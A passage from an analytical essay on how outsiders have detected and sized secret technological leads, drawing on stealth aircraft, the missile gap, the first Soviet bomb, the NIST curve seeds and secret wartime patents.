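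The press then printed very little about stealth for three years, partly because of one editor, Benjamin Schemmer of the *Armed Forces Journal*. According to the House Armed Services Committee's *Leaks of Classified National Defense Information* (1981), he wrote a fairly detailed article in June 1978 using only unclassified sources, but held it back at the Pentagon's request. A reader who remembered the 1976 report might have noticed that nobody followed it up. But a cancelled project would have produced the same silence, so the likelihood ratio of the silence was close to one.

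Some public documents did mention the work. Reporters wrote about an "invisible bomber" in March 1979 after reading a government statement on arms control. When one of them later asked Secretary of Defense Harold Brown how the technology could have been secret, he replied, "Then why are you all here?"

### The announcement of August 1980

Brown was speaking at a press conference on 22 August 1980, after *Aviation Week*, the *Washington Post* and ABC television had all carried leaks within two weeks. ABC broadcast its report on the day officials briefed the House committee and swore its members to secrecy. One member complained that television viewers had received clearer information than the committee.

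Air Force Magazine's *Pentagon News Conference* (1980) is a transcript of the event, at which Brown announced that the United States could build aircraft that existing air defences could not successfully intercept, and that tests had shown the technology worked. William Perry, the official in charge of weapons research, then listed what would stay secret: the techniques, how well each one worked, the characteristics of the aircraft, the spending on each programme and the dates. Brown and Perry admitted that a lead existed but withheld almost everything that would show its size.

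The House committee thought official confirmation was far more useful to the Soviets than unconfirmed rumours. It was right about the programme's existence, because a Secretary of Defense is very unlikely to announce a programme that Congress could discover was imaginary. Brown's word was weaker evidence of how well the aircraft worked. Carter had cancelled the B-1 bomber in 1977, and Ronald Reagan, his opponent in the coming election, was accusing him of neglecting defence. The committee concluded that the announcement was meant to make the administration look good, while Brown insisted he was limiting the damage from the leaks. William Van Cleave, Reagan's defence adviser, told the *Monitor* that the technology's effectiveness had yet to be demonstrated.

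Brown and Perry still revealed some useful numbers. Perry said that annual funding was perhaps 100 times what it had been at the start. The same week, Schemmer reported in *US Has Been Flying Virtually Invisible Aircraft for Over Two Years* that spending in early 1977 had been about $10 million a year. If Perry and Schemmer were counting from the same point, the programme was costing around $1 billion a year by 1980. Schemmer's own figure was hundreds of millions. Either amount is far too much for studies and models, so an outsider could infer that the government was preparing to build aircraft in quantity. Sweetman wrote in 1986 that the Pentagon had classified all the cost figures for the stealth bomber and a new cruise missile so that nobody could use them to work out when either would enter service.

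An attentive listener could also put a rough lower limit on performance. Brown said that the air-launched cruise missile had about a hundredth of the B-1's cross-section, and that the new idea was to go further. By the fourth-root rule, radar would detect such an aircraft at less than a third of the distance at which it detected a B-1. He also said that stealth required new designs, which ruled out a mere coating, but he gave no upper limit on performance. Published guesses at the B-2's cross-section eventually varied widely, and the CIA was partly content with the confusion. According to Westwick, the guesses ran from 0.000001 to 5 square metres, a factor of five million, which corresponds to a factor of about 47 in detection range.

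The denials needed close reading. When a reporter asked about a story that three test aircraft had crashed because of their unorthodox design, Perry called it incorrect. Brown then refused to say whether any had crashed. Both Have Blue prototypes had crashed, the first in 1978 after a hard landing damaged its undercarriage and the second in 1979 after an engine fire. Perry had denied a story that was wrong about the number and the cause, but many listeners probably thought he was denying that any aircraft had crashed.

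### Bases and crashes

Lockheed and the Air Force tested stealth aircraft at Groom Lake in Nevada, now better known as Area 51. A test site is hard to hide or move. In 1962, long before the stealth tests, CIA officials discussed photographing Groom Lake from a U-2 spy plane or a satellite to find out what the Soviets could learn from such pictures. In 1974, American astronauts on the Skylab space station photographed the site by accident, and several agencies argued over whether to release the picture.

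People who knew about the site still could not be sure what was flying there. Richelson's documents show that the Air Force also used it to test Soviet radar equipment and secretly obtained Soviet MiG fighters. When Lieutenant General Robert Bond died in a crash in Nevada in May 1984, some people immediately guessed that he had been flying a stealth aircraft, but a few days later Pentagon sources indicated that the plane was a MiG.

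The crash of 11 July 1986 was much more informative because it happened outside the guarded ranges. At about 2 a.m., an aircraft hit a mountainside near Bakersfield, California, killing the pilot and starting a 150-acre brush fire. The Los Angeles Times' *Stealth Jet Believed to Have Crashed* reported that armed guards kept journalists at least four miles away and that the Air Force closed the airspace above the site. Senior officers said the aircraft was not a stealth bomber but declined to comment when reporters asked whether it was a stealth fighter. Refusing both questions would have revealed little, but answering only the one about the bomber suggested that the aircraft was the fighter. An investigator for a House committee said it was "clearly the F-19", the name outsiders used for the stealth fighter.

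Congress was already investigating the project's security. The Los Angeles Times' *Missing Stealth Data Believed Not in Soviet Hands* reported that the Pentagon could not account for 1,400 secret papers from Lockheed's Burbank plant. The papers reportedly concerned a fighter that the Pentagon would not admit existed. The number of missing papers suggests a large programme.

By 1986, outsiders had a good idea of how many stealth fighters there were and where the Air Force kept them, but they were badly wrong about the aircraft's shape.

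| Question | What outsiders believed | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| When did a prototype first fly? | Early 1978 (Schemmer, 1980) | December 1977 |
| How many fighters were there? | At least 50 (Sweetman, May 1986) | 59 on order and 52 delivered by November 1988 |
| How many stealth aircraft would there be by 1990? | 300 to 400 (an official quoted by Schemmer, 1980) | About 60 |
| Where did the fighters operate from? | Nellis and Tonopah, Nevada (Sweetman's 1986 book) | Tonopah, with a unit assigned to Nellis |
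| How many had crashed before July 1986? | Two, possibly four (press reports, 1986) | Three, including both Have Blues |
| What did the fighter look like? | Smooth and rounded | Flat panels with sharp edges |

Most of the true figures come from the Los Angeles Times' *Stealth Jet Unveiled; It's Been Flying 5 Years* (1988). Sweetman may have overestimated how many were flying in May 1986, since Lockheed had two more years to reach 52. But his estimate was still far more accurate than the forecast in Schemmer's article, which came from a senior defence official with full access and was at least five times too high. The official's secret knowledge of the technology was little help in predicting what the government would decide to buy.

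### The F-19

Sweetman and others could estimate numbers and bases from many small pieces of evidence, but they could not learn the aircraft's shape unless someone saw it. The Air Force flew the fighters only at night, presumably to prevent photographs, as the Los Angeles Times (1987) noted. Outsiders therefore relied on a plausible theory that a stealth aircraft should have no flat surfaces. In September 1980, *Newsweek* reported that stealth involved eliminating flat planes and sharp corners, and mentioned a plan for an aircraft shaped like a manta ray. This was the opposite of the F-117 but a fair description of the B-2, which Northrop had not yet won the contract to build. The article's experts had correctly described one solution without knowing that Lockheed had chosen another.

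The best-known guess was a plastic model that the hobby company Testors put on sale in July 1986. Outsiders called the aircraft the F-19 because official fighter numbers had skipped from F-18 to F-20. *Little Plastic Pieces*, a post on the history blog *The Past Presented*, reproduces a *Wall Street Journal* article about the kit. The kit's designer, John Andrews, had spent ten years building a file on stealth, starting when a 1976 newsletter reported that Lockheed had recalled the retired head of its secret programmes. In 1978, he asked the Air Force about the project, and it replied that nothing was available. "That really turned my lights on," he said, although the Air Force would have given the same answer if it had no such project.

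Andrews also had satellite photographs of the test site and a sketch by an airline pilot, a keen modeller who had seen an unusual aircraft from a distance near Groom Lake in 1983. Andrews thought his model was 80% accurate, but it had a smooth, curved body and looked almost nothing like the F-117. One distant sketch was not enough to correct the general belief that stealth aircraft were curved. The pilot may also have seen a different aircraft, since Northrop's experimental stealth aircraft Tacit Blue, which was curved, was flying from Groom Lake by then.

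Many people treated the model as evidence. News organizations used it to illustrate the 1986 crash, and a congressman waved one at Lockheed executives during a hearing on leaks. Skunk Works employees ordered 100 from a shop in Lancaster, California. The owner assumed this interest meant the model was accurate, though people who knew the real aircraft might have been just as eager to buy a comically wrong one.

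Some of the confusion may have been deliberate. In March 1986, *Aviation Week* reported that the Pentagon and the CIA were spreading false information about 15 to 20 programmes, including the stealth fighter and bomber, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986). If that report was right, some seemingly informative signals about the aircraft might have come from the people hiding it. There is no evidence that they planted the idea of a curved aircraft, which outsiders could easily have reached on their own.

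Andrews later designed a model of another supposed secret aircraft, a spy plane called Aurora. An article posted by the Federation of American Scientists quotes the Air Force denying that it had any successor to its old spy plane, and says Andrews openly hoped the model would sell. Nobody has produced solid evidence that Aurora existed, so this was probably a false alarm.

Even when the Air Force officially unveiled the aircraft in 1988, it released only one photograph, taken from an oblique angle that showed only part of the shape. *Aviation Week* printed a long-distance picture of the full outline five months later, according to the magazine's *Unveiling The Stealth Fighter*. The government had ended the secrecy partly because it limited how the fighters could be used, since they needed to fly in daylight to train with other units.

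### What the Soviets knew

The Soviet Union had three advantages over most outsiders. It had published the key theory, it had known about the American programme since 1975, and, according to Westwick, its military thinkers recognized before most Americans did that stealth combined with precision weapons would change how wars were fought.

They knew much less about the aircraft itself. The CIA's *US Stealth Programs and Technology* (1988) examined Soviet writing on the subject. According to The National Interest's *Desperate for Intel, the Soviets Carefully Read One Western Reporter*, 40% of the references to Western press reports were to Sweetman's work. The CIA concluded that the Soviets probably understood the American programmes well. Sweetman was a good source on numbers and bases, but no published source showed the aircraft's shape correctly.

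American intelligence analysts had the same trouble. In August 1985, almost two years after the F-117 entered service, they wrote a Top Secret estimate of how the Soviets might respond to stealth. Its diagram of a stealth aircraft came from *Aviation Week* and was badly wrong. Richelson suspects that the Air Force had kept information about its own aircraft from the analysts. Because analysts in Washington, Soviet writers and American newspapers were all drawing on the same few journalists, agreement among them was much weaker evidence than it looked.

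Ufimtsev's theory let him calculate how a shape would scatter radar waves, but it did not give the Soviets an aircraft, because someone still had to find a shape that scattered very little and could also fly. Lockheed and Northrop had computer programs to calculate the scattering and test ranges to measure the echoes from models. Many stealthy shapes are unstable in flight, so the aircraft also needed flight computers that could correct their movements faster than a pilot. The US Air Force had been paying for research on radar scattering since the 1950s, without expecting it to lead to anything like stealth.

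Manufacturing was a further obstacle. Workers had to make panels to unprecedented tolerances and handle absorbing materials whose properties changed with temperature and humidity. Johnson claimed that the Soviets could not have copied his SR-71 spy plane even with the blueprints, because they could not work titanium well enough. He had reason to praise his own workshop, but Westwick agrees that manufacturing has kept other countries from copying stealth.

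The Soviet government also had less reason to develop stealth aircraft. Brown estimated that it had spent more than $100 billion on air defence, whereas the United States needed bombers that could get through those defences. The CIA judged in 1984 that Soviet scientists understood the theory about as well as Americans did, but was certain that the Soviet Union had run no stealth programme in the 1970s. The United States was several years ahead in working stealth technology, even though the Soviet Union was at least its equal in theory.

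### Existence, kind and size

The signals differ greatly in which of the three questions they answered.

| Signal | Did a programme exist? | What kind? | How large was the lead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade newsletter, 1976 | Yes | A small one-man aircraft that was hard to detect | No evidence |
| Growth in funding, 1980 | Yes | Real aircraft as well as research | Weak evidence that production was near |
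| Official announcement, 1980 | Yes | New designs, with and without pilots | A rough lower limit on performance |
| Activity at Groom Lake | Only that something secret was flying | No evidence | No evidence |
| The 1986 crash | Yes | A fighter, distinct from the bomber | Weak evidence that the fighter was beyond early testing |
| The 1983 sighting and the F-19 model | Weak evidence | The wrong shape | No evidence |

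The performance gap became clear in January 1991, when F-117s attacked Baghdad through dense radar defences. Iraq shot down no stealth aircraft during the war. Brown's 1980 claim had been broadly true, despite his political motive to exaggerate. One American general had warned at the time that giving the Soviets years of notice would be the "death knell" of the technology, but Iraq's defences still failed after more than ten years' notice. Officials did exaggerate the F-117's accuracy. The Pentagon claimed that 80% of its bombs hit their targets, while congressional auditors put the figure between 41% and 60%.

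To estimate the lead in years, an outsider also had to know how far the Soviets had got. When Schemmer's circulation manager, Nancy Biglin, read his draft in 1980, she asked whether the Russians had one of these aircraft, and then how anyone would know. Brown said he knew of no comparable Soviet effort. In 1984, the CIA thought one had probably begun in the early 1980s, and admitted that it could be well advanced before the agency noticed. Two years later, the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet 'Stealth' Plane Believed Spotted* reported a newsletter's claim that satellites had found a Soviet prototype.

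These statements were enough for a rough estimate. The United States started its programme in 1974 and had a fighter in service nine years later. If the Soviets had started in about 1982 and moved at the same pace, they would have had one in about 1991, eight years after the F-117. The *National Interest* dates Russia's first stealth fighter prototype to 2009, 26 years after the F-117 entered service. The Soviet Union had collapsed in the meantime, which an outsider could not have predicted from evidence about the American aircraft.

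## Estimates that went wrong: the missile gap, the first Soviet bomb and the suspect curves

Outsiders got the shape of the stealth fighter wrong, but they were right that the United States was ahead. Other estimates got the main point wrong. In the late 1950s, American intelligence agencies forecast hundreds of Soviet missiles that did not exist, and ten years earlier they had expected the first Soviet atomic bomb about four years later than it came. Later, many people suspected the NSA of hiding a weakness in a set of public standards, but the evidence now strongly suggests that it did not.

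### The missile gap

On 21 August 1957, the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that can carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. Six weeks later it launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a similar rocket. No American ICBM flew its full range until November 1958, so the Soviet Union did lead in testing. The "missile gap" was the further belief that the Soviet Union would soon have far more ICBMs ready to fire than the United States. John F. Kennedy made it an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

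In the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957), the US intelligence agencies jointly forecast that Soviet units would have their first 10 ICBMs between mid-1958 and mid-1959. They thought the Soviet Union could have 100 about a year later, and 500 within two or three years of the first 10. According to the CIA's *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles*, the agencies had just brought the date for the first 10 forward from 1960–61.

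The agencies had little evidence. They knew of four launches from a new test range, two of which had put satellites into orbit, and they relied partly on Soviet announcements to interpret the launches. They argued that past announcements of this kind had generally reflected "actual performance or assured capability". An intelligence officer on the Joint Staff objected, wrongly, that all four launches belonged mainly to the satellite programme, but the agencies could not disprove this.

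The agencies updated the forecast in 1958 in *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, which the State Department's Office of the Historian has since published. They now expected the Soviet Union to have its first ten missiles in 1959 and thought it could have 500 by 1961 or 1962. They had no direct evidence that it was preparing to produce or deploy ICBMs. A footnote explains that they chose the figures of 100 and 500 arbitrarily, to measure what Soviet industry could achieve. They did not mean them as an estimate of what the Soviet Union would want or have, but anyone who skipped the footnote would have read them as a forecast.

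By August 1960, three years after the first Soviet ICBM test, US intelligence agencies still could not identify one operational launch site outside the test range, or any troops training to use the missiles. The Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* shows that they reasoned about Soviet strategy instead. They calculated how many missiles the Soviet Union would need to destroy America's bomber bases in one salvo, but the answer depended too heavily on their assumptions to be useful. They then disagreed over three possible Soviet programmes, which would produce 200, 400 or 700 launchers by mid-1963.

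The split followed the interests of the armed services. The Air Force, which operated America's bombers and ICBMs, chose the highest figure, and the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, chose the lowest. In a popular history, Gresham writes that the general in charge of the bombers was pressing for about 10,000 Minuteman missiles, ten times as many as the United States eventually built. But a motive does not make a forecast wrong, since the Army and Navy had as clear a motive as the Air Force and their figures turned out to be the closest.

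American satellites began returning photographs of the Soviet Union in August 1960. A year later, the agencies had good coverage of more than half the areas where ICBM sites were most likely. They had also learned what to look for, because sites in the field closely resembled those on the test ranges. In September 1961, they cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (published by the Office of the Historian). The Air Force dissented again.

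The table compares these figures with later findings. Most of the estimates for mid-1961 come from *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), an internal memorandum written that May.

| Estimate | Soviet ICBM launchers around mid-1961 | Soviet ICBM launchers in mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force, August 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| CIA, August 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy, August 1960 | 50 | 200 |
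| CIA, May 1961 | 50–100 | Possibly as many as 450 |
| Air Force, September 1961 | About 50 | About 250 |
| Other agencies, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Later findings | About 4 | 105–120 (in October) |

Even the lowest estimate for 1961 was too high. The United States had several dozen ICBMs by then, so the gap was in America's favour. The last figure for 1963 is itself an American estimate, from the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack*. It falls within the range the agencies gave once they had photographs, and is less than a third of the figure the CIA gave in 1960.

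In 1960 the Army's intelligence chief warned that the failure to find launch sites was itself evidence, and that dismissing it led to "unrealistic over-estimation". The Army was right, but the strength of that evidence depended on how much of the country the agencies could see, and it became strong only when the satellites flew. Suppose the Soviet Union had ten missile complexes scattered at random over the likely areas. Photographs of 5% of those areas would miss all ten about 60% of the time, so finding nothing would mean little. Photographs of half the areas would miss all ten only about once in 1,000 times.

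The agencies concluded in 1961 that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to build only a few of their cumbersome first ICBMs while they developed a better one. The Soviet Union had also deployed 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, mostly within reach of Europe. The agencies saw no reason to change their estimate of that force, which may have been correct all along. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted in 1959 that a single factory had made 250 missiles with hydrogen warheads in a year. That may have been roughly true of the shorter-range missiles, in which case he misled Americans by letting them assume he meant ICBMs.

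### The first Soviet bomb

American forecasters had earlier made the opposite mistake. After the United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945, they overestimated how long it would be the only country to have one. In July 1948, the director of the CIA told President Truman that the Soviet Union might conceivably have a bomb by mid-1950, but the most probable date was mid-1953. The agency repeated both dates a year later. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. A CIA paper dated 20 September, three weeks after the test, still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date.

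The American lead on the atomic bomb lasted just over four years, about half as long as the CIA had thought most likely. The forecasters knew exactly what the Soviet Union had to achieve, because their own country had already done it. James Ellis later made the same kind of mistake about Diffie and Hellman.

The main reason for the error was a misjudgment of the Soviet uranium supply. The American project had depended on rich ore from the Belgian Congo. General Leslie Groves, who had run it, believed that the Soviet Union had no comparable supply and might need as long as 20 years to build a bomb. The Soviets instead mined large quantities of low-grade ore, much of it in occupied East Germany. The forecasters also did not know that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, had given the Soviets a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb was close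 to a copy of it.

Some evidence of a large project did reach the West. By 1947, Western intelligence knew that a chemical works at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, was making refined calcium for the Soviet Union. Calcium of this purity is useful for making uranium metal. The shipments showed that the project needed a lot of uranium metal, but not when a bomb would be ready.

The US Air Force detected the Soviet test within days. On 3 September 1949, a weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive dust on a paper filter. The dust triggered the 112th alert from the Air Force's detection system. The Air Force had traced the previous 111 to natural causes such as volcanoes. More flights collected more dust, and chemists separated out the radioactive elements.

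Those elements showed both what had happened and when. When uranium or plutonium atoms split, they produce many radioactive substances that decay at different, known rates. Molybdenum-99 loses half its atoms every 2.75 days, while barium-140 takes almost 13 days. Ten days after an explosion, about 8% of the molybdenum is left but 58% of the barium, so the ratio of molybdenum to barium has fallen to about a seventh of its starting value. Chemists can calculate the date of the explosion from this ratio. If several pairs of substances give the same date, they all formed at once, as in a bomb. A reactor produces them over weeks or months, so the dates would disagree. The samples pointed to an explosion in the last days of August, and Truman announced it on 23 September.

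The chemists detected the first Soviet test from dust that the wind had carried out of Soviet territory, so they did not have to judge, as the forecasters had, how quickly hidden mines and factories were progressing. Almost nothing but a nuclear explosion could have produced such dust, so its likelihood ratio as evidence of a test was enormous. However, the method could not give warning, because the dust appeared only after the American lead had ended.

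The Soviet news agency responded that the country had possessed the atomic bomb since 1947. This false claim gave analysts a good reason to be cautious about Soviet rocket announcements in 1957, but some trusted them.

### The unexplained seeds

Suspicion of the NSA produced a different kind of error, a false alarm about a secret attack on elliptic curves. In cryptography, an elliptic curve is a set of points that satisfy an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b, where x and y are remainders after division by a large prime. A user picks a secret number, adds a fixed point on the curve to itself that many times, and publishes the resulting point. On a good curve, no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer recover the secret number in a practical amount of time.

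Koblitz and Menezes (2015), in *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma*, recount that mathematicians published a fast attack on one rare kind of curve in 1997, and that members of standards committees worried that other kinds might also prove weak. One committee decided to include randomly chosen curves, because these were unlikely to belong to any special class. Checking a random curve then required a difficult calculation, and the NSA offered to supply suitable ones.

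Each curve came with a seed, an arbitrary 160-bit number. Anyone can run the seed through the hash function SHA-1 and use the output to derive b. Because nobody can reverse the hash, the NSA could not have chosen a weak curve first and found a seed to match. But if it knew of a weakness that nobody else did, it could have tried seeds until one produced a weak curve. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) notes that the agency did not explain where the seeds came from. NIST adopted the curves in 2000. The suspicion grew after the 2013 leaks about the Dual EC random-number generator.

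Koblitz and Menezes thought a trick of this kind very unlikely. Suppose the NSA could break one in 2⁴⁰ of the 256-bit curves that everyone else considered sound. Only about one curve in 2⁸ passes the usual tests, so the agency would need to try about 2⁴⁸ seeds to find one it could break. There would then be about 2²⁰⁹ weak curves, and researchers elsewhere would have had to overlook this whole family for decades. They could more easily have missed a smaller family, but the NSA would have had to try more seeds to find a curve in it.

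In 2017, the cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange told Koblitz and Menezes of a cleverer search that would go through about 2⁷⁰ candidates and work with a family of only 2⁶¹ weak curves. Koblitz and Menezes conceded that they had overstated the technical difficulty. But they calculated that the search would need at least 2⁸⁶ elementary operations, which was almost certainly beyond the NSA in 1997.

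Jerry Solinas, the NSA mathematician said to have produced the NIST curve seeds, reportedly made them by hashing a joke such as "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", but could not remember the wording. He died in early 2023. That year, Valsorda's *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty* offered a reward for the original phrases, and people tried many guesses.

In October 2026, Anthropic reported that an internal version of its AI model Claude had found the source of the seeds, which was an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock, not phrases. *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means* (Owen, 2026) summarizes how. Claude guessed that the programmers had used a generator from a standard 1990s software library, and looked for traces of one. In some of the seeds, the first bit of every 32-bit block was zero. One such generator always produces this pattern,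 which would occur by chance about once in 5,810 times. The generator's arithmetic can also be run backwards, so Claude could recover its starting values, which were times of day in 1997 and 1998.

In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026), Valsorda, who had offered the reward, describes writing his own program and getting the same seeds. The most widely used curve, P-256, came from a run that started at 01:52:34 Universal Time on 16 August 1997, and its seed was the 1,842nd the program tried. All six runs he lists began between about 8 a.m. and 10 p.m. local time in Maryland, where the NSA has its headquarters. These times are weak evidence that someone simply started the program and let it run.

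The NSA could in theory have picked a convenient time, so Valsorda allowed for any second in two years, which gives about 63 million starting times, or 2²⁶. He also let the agency choose freely among the first 16 usable seeds from each starting time, because the program skipped about half the usable ones for reasons nobody has explained. That gives 2³⁰, or about a billion, possible choices. Bernstein and Lange's method needed about a trillion times as many. In Koblitz and Menezes's example, where one sound curve in 2⁴⁰ is weak, the chance that any of the billion would be weak is about 1 in 1,000.

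The discovery shows that the NSA had too little choice to pick curves with a rare weakness, and a common weakness would probably have been found by now. It does not rule out that the agency knew of a secret attack on elliptic curves in 1997. Valsorda now prefers the suspect curves to their best-known rival.

### The NSA's 2015 announcement

In August 2015, the NSA surprised cryptographers by retreating from elliptic curves, which it had promoted for two decades. It advised organizations that had not yet adopted them to avoid spending much on the switch and to prepare for new methods that would resist quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer could break both RSA and elliptic curves. Threatpost quoted the agency as saying that elliptic curves were "not the long term solution many once hoped".

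Koblitz and Menezes collected explanations for the announcement from colleagues and added some of their own. They rejected carelessness at once, because agencies draft such statements word by word and a revised version was much the same. Most of the remaining theories were consistent with the announcement.

| Why the NSA might have said it | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| It could break elliptic curves | It had dropped P-256 from its approved list | It kept the larger P-384, and leaked files showed no such ability |
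| It could break RSA | It still approved RSA keys much weaker than P-384 | No direct evidence that it could |
| It could break the new methods | They were immature, and attacks had succeeded on earlier versions | Russia and China would probably find the same flaws |
| It expected a quantum computer soon | The tone was urgent | It was spending little on building one |
| It thought RSA would survive quantum computers for longer | Larger keys need larger quantum computers | The extra time would probably be short |
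| It wanted to spare government offices two upgrades | An NSA official gave this reason | The advice was addressed to everyone |
| It wanted Russia and China to waste money on quantum computers | The Cold War arms race had strained the Soviet economy | No direct evidence |
| It wanted to escape the Dual EC scandal | It had not consulted NIST or many of its own experts | No direct evidence |

The NSA's decision to drop P-256 but keep a 384-bit curve looked suspicious because it was consistent with a secret attack. The best known attack on a 256-bit curve takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, the square root of the number of points. If the NSA had an attack that needed only the cube root, it would want 384 bits for the same protection. Bernstein and Lange had published a cube-root attack in 2013, but it was impractical because it needed about 2¹⁷¹ steps of preparation. The agency may simply have wanted a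 wider safety margin for secrets that had to last decades.

The budget was better evidence. According to leaked documents, the NSA's quantum computing work was only part of a $79.7 million programme. The whole programme was less than 1% of the $11 billion a year in Schneier's leaked figures. An agency close to success, or afraid that a rival was, would presumably have spent more.

Later events support a fairly literal reading of the announcement. NIST published its first quantum-resistant standards in August 2024, nine years after the announcement. The NSA has told operators of classified American systems to adopt methods from those standards and aims to complete the change by about 2035. Koblitz and Menezes had thought there was plenty of time to improve elliptic curves first, but a change that takes 20 years has to start early. The NSA would also be unlikely to protect American secrets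 with methods it knew how to break.

Outsiders have since found serious flaws in some of the other candidates, as Koblitz and Menezes expected. In 2022, two researchers in Belgium broke one scheme, SIKE, with an ordinary computer. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens another, HAWK. If the NSA had found such flaws in 2015, its advantage would not have lasted long. Embarrassment over Dual EC may still explain why the agency acted so abruptly, since it could have had both motives.

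### Why the same mistakes recur

Planners often have good reason to assume the worst, and outsiders can easily mistake this precaution for what the planners believe. In 1960, the Army's intelligence chief believed that the Soviet Union could fire only a few ICBMs in an emergency, probably from its test sites. He still thought it prudent "for planning purposes" to assume that the first ten were already in service. That assumption was sensible for deciding how to protect American bombers, but it was not his estimate of Soviet strength. Koblitz and Menezes likewise saw no plausible reason to distrust the NSA's curves, but recommended replacing them, partly to reassure the public.

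Assuming that a rival will do what you would do can push an estimate in either direction. The missile forecasters drew on American experience and on what an American planner would want in order to destroy bomber bases, and they overestimated the Soviet force. Groves assumed that the Soviet project would need rich ore because the American one did, and he underestimated it. Such errors are hard to correct. After expecting too many missiles, the agencies came to expect too few later in the 1960s, when, according to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, forecasts failed to recognize how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match American missiles.

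Interested sources are a particular problem when rivals want people to believe the same thing. Khrushchev wanted Americans to think he had many ICBMs, and so did the US Air Force, which wanted more of its own. Their agreement therefore added little. (AI companies also have commercial and political interests in what outsiders believe about their unreleased models.)

Secrecy is also weaker evidence than it looks. The Soviet Union routinely concealed its missile sites, and would have done so whether it had four launchers or 400. The NSA rarely explained its choices in the 1990s, so its silence about the seeds, like its silence about the S-boxes in DES, was about as likely if the seeds were innocent as if they were rigged. Critics of the seeds, unlike critics of Dual EC, had no specific method to point to until Bernstein and Lange described one in 2017, and that method depended on a family of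 weak curves that nobody has found.

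## Weighing the signals and turning them into years

In the historical cases, outsiders relied on eight kinds of signal. The table rates how well each kind showed whether a secret lead existed, what it concerned and how large it was. The ratings are judgements based on a handful of cases.

| Signal | Existence | Kind | Size | Main cause of false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unexplained design choices (DES, SHA, the curve seeds) | Some | Weak until outsiders find the method themselves | Only afterwards | Arbitrary choices that nobody explained |
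| Silence (the fission papers) | Strong if neighbouring topics stay in print | The field only | None | Routine secrecy, or researchers who have moved on |
| Careers (Turing, the algebraic geometer) | Weak | Some | None | Coincidences that look meaningful in hindsight |
| Money and sites (stealth budgets, Groom Lake) | Strong | Weak | Weak | Other secret work with the same budget or site |
| Sightings (the 1983 sketch, the 1986 crash) | Weak, but strong for a crash | Often wrong | Weak at best | A different object from the one people expect |
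| Leaks (the 1976 newsletter, Good's article on Colossus) | Strong | Good, with some wrong details | Rare | One source repeated, bad memories, planted stories |
| Official claims (Brown in 1980, Khrushchev in 1959) | Strong if others can check | Some | A lower limit at best | A motive to boast |
| Demonstrations (Sputnik, the 1949 bomb test, Baghdad in 1991) | Strong | Strong | A lower limit on ability | Taking one success for a large force |

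The most reliable signals were those that would have been hardest to produce without the programme. Sputnik's launch was stronger evidence than any figure Khrushchev gave for missile production, because the launch required a large rocket and he could easily have invented the figure.

Almost none of the signals indicate the size of a lead. A signal from the secret holder can show that the holder has reached a certain point, but the lead in years also depends on how fast everyone else is moving. An outsider estimating the lead in years therefore has to start from how long comparable leads have lasted.

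### Secrets that stay secret

Histories suffer from a selection effect because they can include only the secrets that somebody eventually revealed, which are not a fair sample of all secrets. Outsiders can date IBM's discovery of differential cryptanalysis to 1974 only because Coppersmith disclosed it. If GCHQ had left its papers in the archive, most histories would credit public-key cryptography to Diffie and Hellman alone.

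Selection can distort an estimate in either direction. A lead of a few months rarely makes a good story, so the known cases probably include too few short leads. They also leave out every lead that outsiders have not yet closed, and some of those may be the longest.

A better sample would start from a list of secrets that someone drew up while they were still secret. Patent offices and some people who collect software flaws have such lists.

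### Eleven thousand secret patents

In July 1940, the US Congress gave the Patent Office the power to order inventors to keep their applications secret. Examiners passed anything related to defence to reviewers from the armed forces and other agencies, and one recommendation was enough for an order. Inventors could not appeal, and those who disclosed their inventions risked two years in prison. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) reports that the office had issued 11,182 orders by June 1945, about one for every 25 patent applications filed during the war. In the most affected fields, which included radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber, the orders covered more than half of all applications at the height of the war.

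The government then cancelled nearly all the orders on 30 November 1945. This makes the patents unusually good evidence, because most of them became public whether or not the invention was important or anyone had rediscovered it.

To test how well the secrecy had worked, Gross found 1,143 word stems that first appeared in the title of a patent filed during the war. He tracked how often each one appeared in the text of non-secret patents and in the books that Google has scanned. Until 1945, words from secret patents were no more common than words from other patents. In 1945 the use of words from secret patents jumped in both patents and books, and it stayed higher for at least a decade. In the books, there was no such jump for words from patents that reviewers had considered and left open.

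So people wanted to discuss these ideas and did so as soon as they could. Secrecy orders may not be the whole explanation, since the military was also classifying its own research. The test would also miss anyone who had the same idea under another name, as IBM did with its "T attack". But the test suggests that silence is a less useful signal than the fission papers imply. Flerov noticed a gap because physicists had published on fission and then stopped, whereas an idea kept secret from the beginning leaves no gap to notice.

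Anyone who studied only the inventions released from secrecy in 1945 would miss some of the most valuable ones, which stayed secret longer. Patents under secrecy orders eventually received over one and a half times as many citations as typical patents from the same field and year, so officials had picked out the more important inventions. They exempted the atomic bomb project from the mass release, and most of the nearly 800 orders still in force at the end of 1945 covered nuclear energy. Two cryptographic applications stayed secret until 2000.

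### How secrecy slows everyone else

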